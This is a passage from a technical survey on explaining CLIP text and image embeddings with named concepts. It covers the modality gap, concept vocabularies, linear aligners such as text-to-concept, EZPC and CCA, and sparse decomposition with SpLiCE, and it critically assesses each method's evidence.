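The analyst also has to choose which embeddings to average. Bhalla and colleagues subtract the mean of their vocabulary from the concept embeddings and the mean of MSCOCO pictures from the picture embeddings. The mean of a word list may be a poor choice for explaining a full caption, because subtracting it leaves in whatever makes captions different from single words. Subtracting the mean of captions about food removes "food" from every explanation, which is useful for comparing dishes but misleading if the question is what the caption is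 about.

To check that centring removed nothing important, Bhalla and colleagues explained the image mean with their vocabulary. The result included "flickr", "posed", "pics" and "angle view". They conclude that the mean contains information about the modality and little else. But "posed" describes a picture, and after centring it can appear only if a picture looks more posed than average.

Subtracting a mean $\mu$ from every text embedding $t$ leaves CLIP's zero-shot predictions unchanged, but rescaling the results to unit length can change them, because it lengthens some vectors more than others. If a text's embedding is close to the mean, $t-\mu$ is short, and rescaling enlarges any noise in it along with the meaning. The length of $t-\mu$ is therefore worth recording before rescaling.

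### The modality gap

The modality gap between text and image embeddings matters when an analyst uses concept words to explain a picture or uses pictures to test what a text vector means, but it doesn't affect an analysis that compares texts only with other texts.

*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap as the distance between the mean text embedding and the mean image embedding. It also reports the average cosine between matching pictures and texts, because a small distance between the means doesn't guarantee that matching pairs are close. In the paper's MSCOCO experiments, ordinary CLIP training gave a distance of 0.47 and an average cosine of 0.34. An earlier method for reducing the gap cut the distance to 0.17, but the cosine fell to 0.11.

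Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, studied the direction of the gap between text and image embeddings in several CLIP and SigLIP models. The direction along which the pooled embeddings vary most accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the text and image means, so the distinction between text and image is the largest single source of variation in the pool. Subtracting each mean from its own embeddings doesn't erase this distinction completely, since the two distributions still differed in 21 of 23 combinations of model and dataset.

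#### Competing explanations of the gap

The oldest explanation for the modality gap is initialisation. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trace this explanation to Liang and colleagues, who found that untrained encoders already map their inputs into separate narrow cones. Training then fails to bring the cones together.

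Mager and colleagues tested whether a gap can arise between two sets of embeddings that overlap at first. To create this overlap, they gave two image encoders identical initial weights and trained them on differently distorted views of the same handwritten digits. With a scale factor of 100, the value that CLIP reaches in training, the sets separated immediately. The distance between their means ended at 0.75, and a linear probe could classify embeddings by encoder with perfect accuracy. With a scale factor of about 11, the distance was only 0.07.

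Their explanation is that a high scale factor makes the loss from an error large. Suppose a picture has one right and one wrong caption. If the right caption's cosine is higher by 0.1, the loss at a scale factor of 100 is about 0.00005. If it is lower by 0.1, the loss is about 10. Halving the difference raises the first loss to about 0.007 and lowers the second to about 5. An encoder that can't avoid some errors therefore reduces its average loss by making all the cosines more alike. One way is to gather the texts in a tight cluster some distance from the pictures.

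Levi and Gilboa also attribute the geometry to unavoidable errors, especially "false negatives". A common caption such as "a dog on grass" may fit several pictures in a batch, but the loss treats all except one as mismatches. A text near the mean has similar cosines with many pictures, which limits the penalty. If so, frequent concepts should lie closer to the mean. Levi and Gilboa report a correlation of 0.9998 between a text's average cosine with all the others and its cosine with the mean, but this is nearly an arithmetical identity and gives little evidence of how often a concept occurs in the training data.

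Their experiment on the loss is better evidence. They shifted the embeddings of 5,000 MSCOCO images towards and away from the origin and recalculated CLIP's loss. Moving them towards the origin reduced the loss for images that CLIP matched correctly and increased it for the others. The total loss was lowest when the embeddings were near their trained position.

Sharma and Saxena also list unequal information among the proposed causes of the gap, since a picture usually shows far more than its caption mentions. The digit experiment shows that a gap can form without this inequality, because both encoders received views of the same kind. Unequal information may still contribute in CLIP, since vague captions fit many pictures and so produce more of the unavoidable errors on which the other explanations depend.

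#### Effects of closing the gap

Sharma and Saxena compared four operations that people call "removing the gap". The "main direction" in the table is the direction along which the pooled embeddings vary most. The retrieval and search scores run from 0 to 1.

| Operation | Classification accuracy | Finding pictures for texts and vice versa | Searching texts and pictures together |
|---|---|---|---|
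| Subtract each modality's average along the main direction | −2.1 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the main direction | −2.1 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the main direction, then rescale | −9.1 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's full mean, then rescale | +2.5 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

All four operations help when texts and pictures share one search index. Without them, a text query almost always ranks other texts above the matching picture. Most of the operations hurt classification and ordinary retrieval, because the main direction also contains differences between individual texts. Rescaling the vectors after the deletion does further damage, because the deletion leaves them with different lengths. Full centring, which Bhalla and colleagues use, performs best in these tests, with only a small loss in ordinary retrieval.

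Changing the training gives similarly mixed results. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO with a very low scale factor, which almost closed the gap, but zero-shot ImageNet accuracy was 15.5%, compared with 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. They did better by contrasting each embedding with a few from the same modality as well as with those from the other. With 1% mixing, the distance between the means fell from 0.88 to 0.12 and accuracy rose to 54.0%.

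Grassucci and colleagues added terms to the loss that pull matching pairs together and spread different pairs apart. On MSCOCO, the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.03, and a score for grouping pictures and texts by subject rose from 13.0 to 23.6 out of 100. The share of queries whose top result was correct fell from 74.6% to 70.3%, though they describe retrieval as mostly unaffected. An analyst explaining an existing model should avoid retraining anyway, because the explanation would then describe a different model.

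### Building a concept vocabulary

The best-known general vocabulary is the one Bhalla and colleagues built for SpLiCE, their method for writing an embedding as a weighted sum of a few concepts. They took it from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs on which many CLIP variants were trained:

1. Discard captions of sexual or otherwise unsafe content, then count single words and two-word phrases.
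2. Prune the list until no two entries have embeddings with a cosine above 0.9.
3. Drop a two-word phrase if its embedding has a cosine above 0.9 with the average of its two words, since it then adds little to them.
4. Keep the 10,000 most frequent words and the 5,000 most frequent phrases.

This list doesn't depend on a particular task and includes concepts that an expert might not think of. Its size seems to matter more than its exact source. A list of 10,000 words from MSCOCO captions worked almost exactly as well as one from LAION, while lists of 5,000 gave lower zero-shot accuracy. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) reuses the recipe for 10,000 single words and rescales the embeddings before and after centring them.

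Frequency also determines what the list leaves out. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) reports that LAION-400M captions generally mention objects, colours and food more often than mental states or moral judgments. The list also lacks specialist terms. Bhalla and colleagues found no good one- or two-word descriptions for many of ImageNet's animals, such as the red-breasted merganser, and accuracy rose considerably when they added the class names. But explaining a class by its own name is circular, so *V2C-CBM* (2025) excludes concepts that contain a class name. Its vocabulary combines everyday words into adjective–noun pairs and longer phrases with relations such as "made of".

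A language model can supply the missing attributes, but some of its suggestions are useless. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) collects examples from published lists for classifying birds, including "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "loud, rasping voice", all of which had passed the original authors' filters. CLIP produces an embedding for any text, so even these phrases have a cosine with every bird. If "loud, rasping voice" scores highly, it is probably because similar words appeared in captions of certain birds, since a photograph can't show a sound. In SpLiCE, replacing the caption vocabulary with concepts from a language model also made zero-shot accuracy and reconstruction significantly worse.

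Lists for a single class can be shorter and more detailed. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for 25 visible attributes of each class, each two or three words long. For cats, these might include "pointy ears" and "green eyes". A filter removes filler words such as "object", repeated entries and most phrases that contain the class name. The program then ranks the remaining phrases by their cosine similarity to the average embedding of up to 100 pictures of the class. Going down the ranking, it skips any phrase whose cosine similarity to a phrase already chosen is 0.80 or more. If ten rounds don't yield 25 concepts, it accepts further suggestions without the CLIP checks.

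This procedure suits Akash and colleagues' purpose of explaining image classifiers. If it were used to explain the text embedding of "cat", it would partly determine the answer in advance, because the list contains only phrases that CLIP already places near pictures of cats. Separate lists for "cat" and "dog" also make the two explanations hard to compare. An analyst who wants to know how the texts differ should merge the lists and use the merged list for both.

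### Errors that a vocabulary introduces

Captions from the web contain tags and stock phrases as well as ordinary words. SpLiCE's explanation of a black-and-white photograph includes "blackandwhite bw", which a reader can decipher. The phrase "last post", in its explanation of the image mean, is harder to interpret. One of the top concepts for pictures of face powder was "benefit", which Bhalla and colleagues recognised as a cosmetics brand whose name appears in the pictures. A reader who takes the word in its usual sense would misunderstand the explanation.

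*VIGOR* (2026) gives a language model the whole vocabulary and prompts it to find spelling variants, near-synonyms and concepts that combine others in the list. Its rule for near-synonyms is to merge two concepts if they would produce indistinguishable photographs in most contexts. This rule fits what CLIP learns better than a dictionary would, but it relies on the language model's predictions of what the photographs would look like.

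A cosine threshold takes less work but can delete the wrong entries. The antonym pairs in Bhalla and colleagues' test had an average cosine of 0.72 before centring, with a standard deviation of 0.11. A threshold of 0.80 on uncentred embeddings is less than one standard deviation above that average, so it could remove one word from many such pairs. Even a threshold of 0.9 could affect a few pairs. Applying the threshold after centring would reduce this risk, but the analyst would need to choose a new value.

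If near-synonyms remain in the list, one can take the weight that another would have received. *ConceptBasis* (2026) tested SpLiCE on 174 concepts with labelled pictures. SpLiCE used an average of 13.5 concepts per picture, but it gave a concept's exact name zero weight in 92.7% of the pictures that showed the concept, averaged across concepts. For 41 concepts, the exact name had zero weight in every such picture. SpLiCE used nearby words instead. A word's absence from an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, and a reader should look for related words first.

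The vocabulary's level of detail also matters. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), a sparse autoencoder learns directions from the data, and each direction is then named after the closest vocabulary entry. Two visually different directions were both named "tree". Adding more specific phrases changed one name to "christmas tree" and the other to "tree in field". Removing the original name from the vocabulary produced worse names, such as "ornaments" and "branches". Such a method always returns the nearest available name, however poor the match, so an explanation should include the cosine as well as the word.

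Labelled pictures can reveal a bad concept vector, but a vector can also perform badly because the labels are wrong. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a test of SigLIP concept vectors on Broden, a collection of pictures with concept labels. The researchers inspected the worst-performing concepts by hand, found that the labels were wrong, and excluded 27 concepts, leaving 143. An analyst should look at some of the pictures before dropping a word because its vector performs badly.

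## Aligning embeddings with concepts through a learned linear map

The simplest way to explain a text embedding is to list its cosines with the concept vectors in the vocabulary. But these cosines don't add up to the score CLIP gives the text for a picture, so they can't show how much each concept contributed to a prediction. They also work only within CLIP's space, so an analyst can't use them to compare the word "striped" with the features of a vision model that has no text encoder. An aligner, a learned linear or affine map from one space into another, can help with both problems.

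### Text-to-concept

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, used an aligner to connect CLIP's text embeddings to vision models trained on pictures alone. Write $f(x)$ for such a model's feature vector for picture $x$, and $E(x)$ for CLIP's image embedding of the same picture. They ran the ImageNet training pictures through both models and fitted a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ by least squares:

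$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wf(x_i)+b-E(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The fit needs no captions or class labels. Moayeri and colleagues allowed only affine maps because a more flexible function might change what the features mean. After fitting, $Wf(x)+b$ lies in CLIP's space, and its cosine with a text embedding $t$ measures how well the text fits the picture as the other model represents it. The numerator of that cosine is

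$$t^\top\big(Wf(x)+b\big)=(W^\top t)^\top f(x)+t^\top b$$

so the aligner in effect turns each text into a direction $W^\top t$ in the other model's feature space, plus a constant. A new concept takes one pass through the text encoder and no further training.

Across many pairs of models, the fitted map often explained more than 60% of the variance in the target features. Maps from CLIP into other models worked less well, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to CLIP having fewer dimensions.

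They then used the aligned features for zero-shot classification. The vision models had about 25 million parameters and were trained only on ImageNet, while the CLIP image encoder had about 80 million. On a task with 17 broad animal categories, such as turtle and lizard, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy, compared with 6% for random guessing. Most models barely beat chance at recognising digits. Most did better than CLIP at naming colours, but the colour test consisted of only eleven single-coloured patches, so each patch accounted for nine percentage points.

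Moayeri and colleagues conclude that vision models learn far more than they are explicitly trained to learn. The features must contain the information in a form that a linear map can extract. But the aligner's training data included CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet pictures, and the animal categories come from ImageNet. The aligner was therefore trained on where CLIP places pictures of turtles, even though nobody supplied the word "turtle".

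The training objective affects which concepts the linear map preserves. Moayeri and colleagues also trained a variant of the aligner to classify ImageNet pictures, using the text embeddings of the class names as a fixed classifier. Compared with least squares, this raised zero-shot accuracy by 5 percentage points on tasks related to ImageNet and lowered it by 11 on unrelated ones, such as textures and hair colour. An aligner trained this way can discard information that doesn't help separate the ImageNet classes.

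Reliability also varies by concept. For 28 attributes with human labels, the cosines with aligned features had an average AUROC of 0.8, meaning a picture with the attribute outranked one without it 80% of the time. Attributes that name parts scored highest and colours scored lowest, despite the good results on colour patches.

#### From a vector back to words

Moayeri and colleagues call the reverse procedure concept-to-text. They map a vector from a vision model into CLIP's space and pass it to ZeroCap, a captioning method that uses a CLIP embedding to steer the language model GPT-2. To test this, they took the weight vectors that three classifiers use to recognise each ImageNet class and had ZeroCap complete the phrase "Image of a" with one word. Crowd workers who looked at pictures of the class judged the word relevant in 92–95% of cases, depending on the classifier.

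Relevance is a lenient standard, since "dog" would count as relevant for a beagle. GPT-2 also produces a word for any vector, meaningful or not, so a sensible-looking word is weak evidence until someone checks it against pictures.

#### Aligning only what drove a prediction

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, reuse the affine aligner but object to applying it to the features of a whole image, because those features describe everything in the image, including things that did not influence the prediction. In their example, text-to-concept explains a "cat" prediction with "cushions".

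The TEXTER method finds the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction and synthesises a picture that activates them strongly. It then aligns the picture's features and retrieves the closest phrases from a list. For the cat, the result was "whisker spots". With an ordinary vision transformer, the classifier gave the synthetic pictures the original label 11% of the time. This rose to 99% when TEXTER selected units of a sparse autoencoder instead of the model's own neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few learned directions.

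Yamauchi and colleagues scored the explanations by their similarity to the synthetic pictures. For a ResNet-50 classifier, the average CLIP similarity was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for text-to-concept and 0.205 for random phrases from the list. This test favours TEXTER because it generates the pictures and selects phrases to match them. The phrases came from language and vision-language models that were given the predicted class, so even a random choice would sound fairly plausible.

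CLIP's own image encoder needs no aligner, because the contributions of its parts already lie in the shared space. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) labelled attention heads with the texts that account for most of the variation in their output. They found that some heads specialise in properties such as shape, colour or location.

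### A shared concept space for pictures and class names

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, published in March 2026, applies one linear map to both sides of CLIP's comparison. The method, EZPC, uses a matrix $A$ with one column for each of $m$ concepts. For an image embedding $v$ and the text embedding $t$ of a class name, the concept scores are $A^\top v$ and $A^\top t$. Multiplying them concept by concept and adding up gives the score for the class:

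$$s(v,t)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}(A^\top v)_j\,(A^\top t)_j=v^\top AA^\top t$$

Each product is one concept's contribution. It is large when the picture and the class name both score highly on the concept. It is also positive when both scores are negative, so a concept that fits neither can still count in favour of the match.

CLIP's own score is $v^\top t$, without $AA^\top$ in the middle. In the following example, the embeddings are (0.8, 0.6) for the picture, (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "dog". The vocabulary contains two near-synonyms with the same vector.

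| Concept | Vector | Picture | "cat" | "dog" | Product for "cat" | Product for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whiskers | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| long whiskers | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| floppy ears | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Sum | | | | | 1.60 | 1.44 |

The concept scores favour "cat", but CLIP scores "dog" higher, at 0.96 against 0.80 for "cat". The vocabulary names whiskers twice, so they count twice in the concept scores. EZPC corrects such distortions by adjusting $A$ during training.

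#### The two losses

Write $\Phi$ for the matrix whose columns are the text embeddings of the concept phrases. Training starts from $A=\Phi$, and a matching loss keeps $A$ close to it:

$$L_{\text{match}}=\frac{1}{dm}\sum_{i,j}(A_{ij}-\Phi_{ij})^2$$

Here $d$ is the length of the embeddings. The reconstruction loss compares how the two kinds of score distribute probability over the classes, averaged over a batch of $B$ pictures:

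$$L_{\text{recon}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}_k\, s(v_i,t_k)\ \Big\Vert\ \mathrm{softmax}_k\, v_i^\top t_k\Big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The total loss is $L_{\text{match}}+\lambda L_{\text{recon}}$. Training leaves CLIP unchanged and uses pictures without their labels.

The reconstruction loss is essential. With $A=\Phi$, accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, was 1.3% for the 80 classes used in training and zero for the other 20. A model that gave every picture the same one of the 80 labels would score almost the same. This is probably because all text embeddings share a component. Two concept vectors in $\Phi$ have an average cosine of 0.69, so $\Phi\Phi^\top$ mainly measures how far an embedding lies along the shared direction, and the model predicts the class name that lies furthest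 along it, whatever the picture shows.

#### Accuracy compared with other methods

The paper compares EZPC with CLIP and two other concept methods, SpLiCE and Z-CBM. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) introduced Z-CBM, which uses a bank of about five million phrases from captions. For each image, Z-CBM retrieves the 2,048 nearest phrases, rebuilds the image embedding from a subset of them and classifies the rebuilt embedding.

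All four used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and chose among all of a dataset's classes, 80% of which were available for training EZPC. The first four columns of figures give the harmonic mean of the accuracy on those 80% and the accuracy on the other 20%. The last column gives the share of pictures for which EZPC and CLIP chose the same class.

| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE | EZPC agrees with CLIP |
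|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures of objects) | 40.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% | 27.0% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 69.3% | 68.2% | 58.5% | 38.9% | 92.9% |
| CUB (bird species) | 47.4% | 46.5% | 18.9% | 7.0% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 53.0% | 48.1% | 46.2% | 30.0% | 72.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2% | 35.2% | 35.7% | 28.2% | 79.9% |

EZPC stays within about one point of CLIP except on the full ImageNet. It takes 5.9 milliseconds per picture, of which CLIP accounts for 5.8, compared with 339 for SpLiCE and 542 for Z-CBM.

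The comparison isn't quite even, because EZPC trains on pictures from each dataset to match CLIP's scores, while the other two are meant to rebuild the image embedding and involve no training. EZPC's concepts also come from the language model GPT-3, which was given the names of each dataset's classes, so the vocabulary may already suit the classes left out of training. A transfer test is more convincing. A map trained on ImageNet-100 reached 36.3% on CIFAR-100, against 38.7% for CLIP, and 46.1% on the bird species, against 47.1%.

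#### The trade-off set by λ

A higher λ gives more weight to imitating CLIP and less to keeping the columns of $A$ near their names. On ImageNet-100, the harmonic mean was 35.8% at λ = 0.01, 63.0% at 0.1, 68.2% at 1 and 69.5% at 10, and then levelled off. But at λ = 100, unrelated concepts appeared among the leading concepts in the example explanations. The paper uses λ = 1 for most datasets and λ = 5 for birds and scenes, values chosen partly by inspecting the explanations. This choice is hard to reproduce on a new vocabulary, because selecting for accuracy alone would always lead to higher values.

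Even at these settings, some explanations contain odd entries. "A hammock" appears for a picture of the sea with no hammock in it, and "a pack of dholes" (Asian wild dogs) appears for the cardinal, a red bird. The class name's own score is one factor in the product, so concepts associated with the word "sea", such as the hammock, can rank highly with little support from the picture.

### How far EZPC's explanation applies to CLIP

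The paper describes its explanations as faithful by construction because the contributions add up exactly to the score. This is true of the surrogate score $v^\top AA^\top t$, and it would also be true of CLIP's score if $AA^\top$ were the identity matrix. However, training rescales every column of $A$ to length one, so the diagonal of $AA^\top$ sums to the number of concepts, which is 4,751 for ImageNet. The identity's diagonal would sum to 1,024, the number of dimensions in this CLIP model's embeddings, so the two matrices can't be equal.

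The surrogate can still rank the classes as CLIP does, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. The agreement column shows how often their top choices match. They differ for about 28% of the ImageNet images, and for those EZPC explains a prediction that CLIP didn't make.

The reported divergences, 0.00008 for ImageNet and less for the other datasets, look much better than this because the reconstruction loss leaves out CLIP's scale factor of about 100. Without that factor, all classes get nearly equal probabilities, and two nearly uniform distributions always have a small divergence. The divergence is then roughly half the variance of the differences between the two sets of scores, so 0.00008 corresponds to a typical discrepancy of about 0.013 per class. That is large enough to shift the probabilities noticeably once the scale factor is restored. Agreement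 on the top class is therefore a better measure of the imitation.

Agreement also depends on vocabulary size. On ImageNet-100, it was 69% with 250 randomly chosen concepts, 89% with 1,000 and 93% with all 4,751. With fewer concepts than dimensions, some directions of the embedding have no effect on any concept score, so the scores don't reflect differences between class names along those directions.

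After training, the average cosine between a column and the text embedding of its phrase was 0.65. The paper takes this as evidence that the columns keep their meaning, but the average cosine between two different phrases in $\Phi$ is higher, at 0.69. The columns may still have kept their meaning, if training mostly changed the component that the embeddings share and left the parts specific to each concept intact. Centring the columns and the phrases before comparing them would settle this, as would checking whether each column is closer to its own phrase than to the others.

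The evidence from pictures is favourable but narrow. The pictures that scored highest for "large wings" were of birds. For one species, the indigo bunting, the image region that scored highest for "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird in 97% of the pictures, compared with 2% for "a red face".

The paper also tests the explanations by removing concepts. Subtracting the ten largest contributions changed the predicted class for 16.9% of 5,000 pictures, and subtracting ten random ones changed it for 1.4%. But the test doesn't show that CLIP relied on those concepts, because the contributions are subtracted from the surrogate score, and removing the largest terms of a sum is bound to matter more than removing random ones.

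### Canonical correlation analysis

EZPC uses the same map for images and texts, although their embeddings have different means and vary in different ways. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) learns a separate map for each by finding directions in the image and text spaces along which matching pairs are most strongly correlated.

Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, apply it to finished CLIP embeddings. Write $\Sigma_v$ and $\Sigma_t$ for the covariance matrices of the centred image and text embeddings, and $\Sigma_{vt}$ for the covariance between them. The solution takes one singular value decomposition:

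$$\Sigma_v^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{vt}\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}=Q_vSQ_t^\top,\qquad U=\Sigma_v^{-1/2}Q_v,\qquad V=\Sigma_t^{-1/2}Q_t$$

$U$ maps image embeddings, $V$ maps text embeddings, and the diagonal of $S$ contains the correlations. The factors with exponent $-1/2$ whiten each space, rescaling it so that all directions vary equally. If stripes change image embeddings a lot and text embeddings only slightly, whitening removes that difference in scale, so only the correlation matters.

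CCA doesn't require retraining CLIP or choosing a learning rate. Gordon and colleagues also show that, on whitened embeddings, CCA maximises the part of the contrastive loss that rewards similarity within matching pairs, but its objective omits the part that penalises similarity between mismatched pairs.

The resulting directions have no names, so Gordon and colleagues build a concept dictionary from the image side, $\Sigma_vU$, and compare each direction with the average image embedding of each ImageNet class. An assignment algorithm then pairs directions and classes one to one to maximize the total cosine. This step needs labelled pictures, and some directions may get a poor name. The summed correlation also stays the same if the analyst rotates the chosen image and text directions together, so a high sum doesn't by itself identify a direction for "beagle".

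SCoCCA explains a new picture by writing its embedding as a weighted sum of these directions, with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. On 500 ImageNet classes, the rebuilt embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals and gave 74% zero-shot accuracy, compared with 75% for CLIP and 48% for SpLiCE. Setting a concept's weight to zero lowered a classifier's probability for the matching class by 0.87 on average, compared with 0.20 for SpLiCE.

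SCoCCA achieves these gains with longer explanations. The ten largest weights accounted for 30% of the squared total in SCoCCA and 89% in SpLiCE. SCoCCA was most accurate when it used about half of its weights, or some 250 concepts. A list that long reconstructs the embedding well, but few people would read it as an explanation. SCoCCA also decomposes only pictures. An analyst could use $V$ to place a text in the correlated space, but would need separate evidence that the concept names, which were chosen from pictures, fit the text coordinates.

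### Giving the text its own concept scores

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan et al., 2026) replaces CLIP's comparison of image and text embeddings with a comparison of two lists of concept scores. Its model, MM-CBM, adds a trained layer to each of CLIP's frozen encoders to turn the embedding into a list of scores, one per concept. The model sets negative scores to zero, which avoids EZPC's problem of two negative scores multiplying to give a positive. It then multiplies the two lists concept by concept, divides by their vector lengths and adds up the products. The version trained for a particular dataset counts only the five largest products.

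The text scores can be interpreted without an image. For the query "crane", the highest-scoring concepts were "crane", "cranes", "heavy equipment" and "forklift". Specifying that the crane was an animal added "wildlife" and "wild animals". For "spotted fur", four of the top five concepts were about fur ("fur coat", "fur collar", "faux fur" and "fur trim"), and only the fifth, "leopard print", related to spots.

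It is doubtful that this describes CLIP's text embedding, because Shi and colleagues train the text layer to match similarities between labels and concepts computed by a different sentence encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2. The layer can use only what CLIP's embedding contains, but it is trained to reproduce the other encoder's associations, such as which concepts are close to "crane". For pictures, the targets come from an object detector that often ignores relations between objects. When Shi and colleagues gave the detector false phrases that named the right objects, such as a dog resting beside a frisbee for a picture of a dog jumping for one, it accepted 97% of them.

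For zero-shot use, MM-CBM was trained on a large set of captioned pictures with SpLiCE's vocabulary. Its accuracy averaged 9.8 percentage points below CLIP's across seven datasets. The gap was small for the ten everyday categories of CIFAR-10 (95.3% against 96.2%) and large for bird species (36.3% against 62.3%), perhaps because a general vocabulary lacks the details that distinguish one species from another.

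In MM-CBM, the leading concepts determine the prediction. The version trained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 81.7%. Accuracy was 79.2% with only the three largest contributions kept, 54.9% with only three random ones kept, and 12.9% with the three largest removed. A user can also correct a mistake by editing the text scores. In one example, the model wrongly chose "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", and setting that concept's score to zero for the class name fixed the prediction. These results apply to MM-CBM, and CLIP may reach the same answer in another way.

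### Choosing a method

None of these maps is needed for a question about texts alone, such as how "sea" differs from "lake". Centred cosines with the vocabulary use CLIP unchanged, whereas with any extra training, the explanation may describe what the training added instead of the embedding. Linear maps that restore attribute binding have a different purpose, since they change what the cosine measures.

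The affine aligner is the right tool when the features come from a vision model without a text encoder. Least squares is the safer objective unless all the concepts of interest resemble the training classes. EZPC is suited to explaining why CLIP scored one class name above another for a picture, provided the analyst sets aside pictures on which the two models disagree and checks the leading columns against their names. CCA suits someone who has many matching pairs and cares more about accurate reconstruction than about a short list. MM-CBM suits a user willing to lose some accuracy by replacing CLIP with a model whose reasoning can be inspected.

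Explaining CLIP's own score without a surrogate is also possible. Suppose that a text embedding is a weighted sum of concept vectors $\varphi_j$ plus a remainder $r$. Its score for a picture then splits exactly:

$$t=\sum_j w_j\varphi_j+r\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad v^\top t=\sum_j w_j\,v^\top\varphi_j+v^\top r$$

The concept vectors keep their original names because training does not change them. The last term measures how much of CLIP's score for that picture the concepts do not explain.

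## Writing a text embedding as a sparse sum of named concepts

Splitting CLIP's score into contributions from concepts requires a weight for each concept. SpLiCE (Bhalla et al., 2024) finds these weights by searching for a few concept vectors whose weighted sum is close to the embedding. For the caption "a yellow fruit in a bowl", the sum might be 0.5 times the vector for "fruit", plus 0.4 times "yellow", plus 0.3 times "bowl". Bhalla and colleagues designed the method for pictures, and most of the evidence about it comes from them. The calculation is the same for texts, and a little simpler, because the caption and the concept names go through the same encoder.

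### When a short sum exists

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions that together guarantee a short sum. They assume that a list of non-negative numbers $\omega$ records how strongly each concept is present in a text or picture, and that everything else about it, such as the lighting or the choice between two synonyms, carries no meaning.

1. **Few concepts.** Only a few entries of $\omega$ are above zero.
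2. **Meaning only.** The embedding depends on $\omega$ and not on the meaningless details.
3. **Linearity.** The embedding is a linear function of $\omega$.
4. **Alignment.** A text and a picture with the same $\omega$ have the same embedding.

The proof is short. Write $g(\omega)$ for the embedding of a text with concept list $\omega$, and $e_i$ for the list that contains only concept $i$, at strength one. Then $\omega=\sum_i\omega_i e_i$, and linearity gives

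$$t=g(\omega)=\sum_i \omega_i\,g(e_i)$$

The first condition ensures that this sum has few terms. But $g(e_i)$ is the embedding of an ideal text that expresses only concept $i$, and an analyst has only the concept's name. The formal proof therefore adds a fifth assumption, that the name's embedding equals $g(e_i)$. Explaining a text requires this assumption, though not alignment with pictures. The assumption is doubtful, since the embedding of "boxer" mixes a dog with an athlete, and Trager and colleagues classified photographs better with averaged "ideal words" than with the embeddings of real words.

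Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold exactly. If the concepts are single words, "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" have the same $\omega$. The conditions would then give both captions the same embedding, but CLIP's embeddings of such pairs differ.

### A test of linearity

Linearity is the most demanding condition, and Bhalla and colleagues tested a simple case of it. They joined two MSCOCO captions into one text, then found the weighted sum of the two captions' embeddings that best matched the joined text's embedding. The average weights were 0.59 for the first caption and 0.47 for the second, and the sum had a cosine of 0.88 with the joined text's embedding. For pairs of pictures pasted into opposite corners of a blank image, the weights were between 0.42 and 0.48 and the cosine was about 0.76.

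A cosine of 0.88 is far above chance. If any two unrelated captions have a cosine of 0.3, the best weighted sum of two captions' embeddings has a cosine of only about 0.37 with the embedding of an unrelated third caption. Still, $1-0.88^2$ is 0.23, so nearly a quarter of the joined embedding's squared length lies outside the span of the two captions' embeddings.

The test is also easy, because two captions placed end to end hardly affect each other's meaning, whereas "toy" changes what "elephant" means in "toy elephant". The unequal weights suggest that the encoder gives more weight to what comes first. If so, the same concepts in a different order would produce a somewhat different sum.

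### Finding the weights

For a text embedding $t$ and a vocabulary of $M$ concepts with mean embedding $\mu$, the steps are:

1. Centre every concept embedding with $\mu$. The resulting vectors $c_1,\dots,c_M$ form the columns of a matrix $C$.
2. Centre $t$ in the same way to get $\tilde t$, and record the length $\rho$ of $t-\mu$.
3. Find the weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \frac12\lVert Cw-\tilde t\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j$$

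4. List the concepts whose weights are above zero, largest first.

The first term measures how far the sum is from the embedding. The second adds $\lambda$ for every unit of weight, which makes most weights exactly zero. Statisticians call this kind of regression the lasso. Penalising the number of concepts would be more direct, but choosing the best ten from 10,000 could mean searching about $10^{33}$ combinations. The lasso replaces that search with a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly.

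Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, states the conditions that identify a solution. With non-negative weights they become

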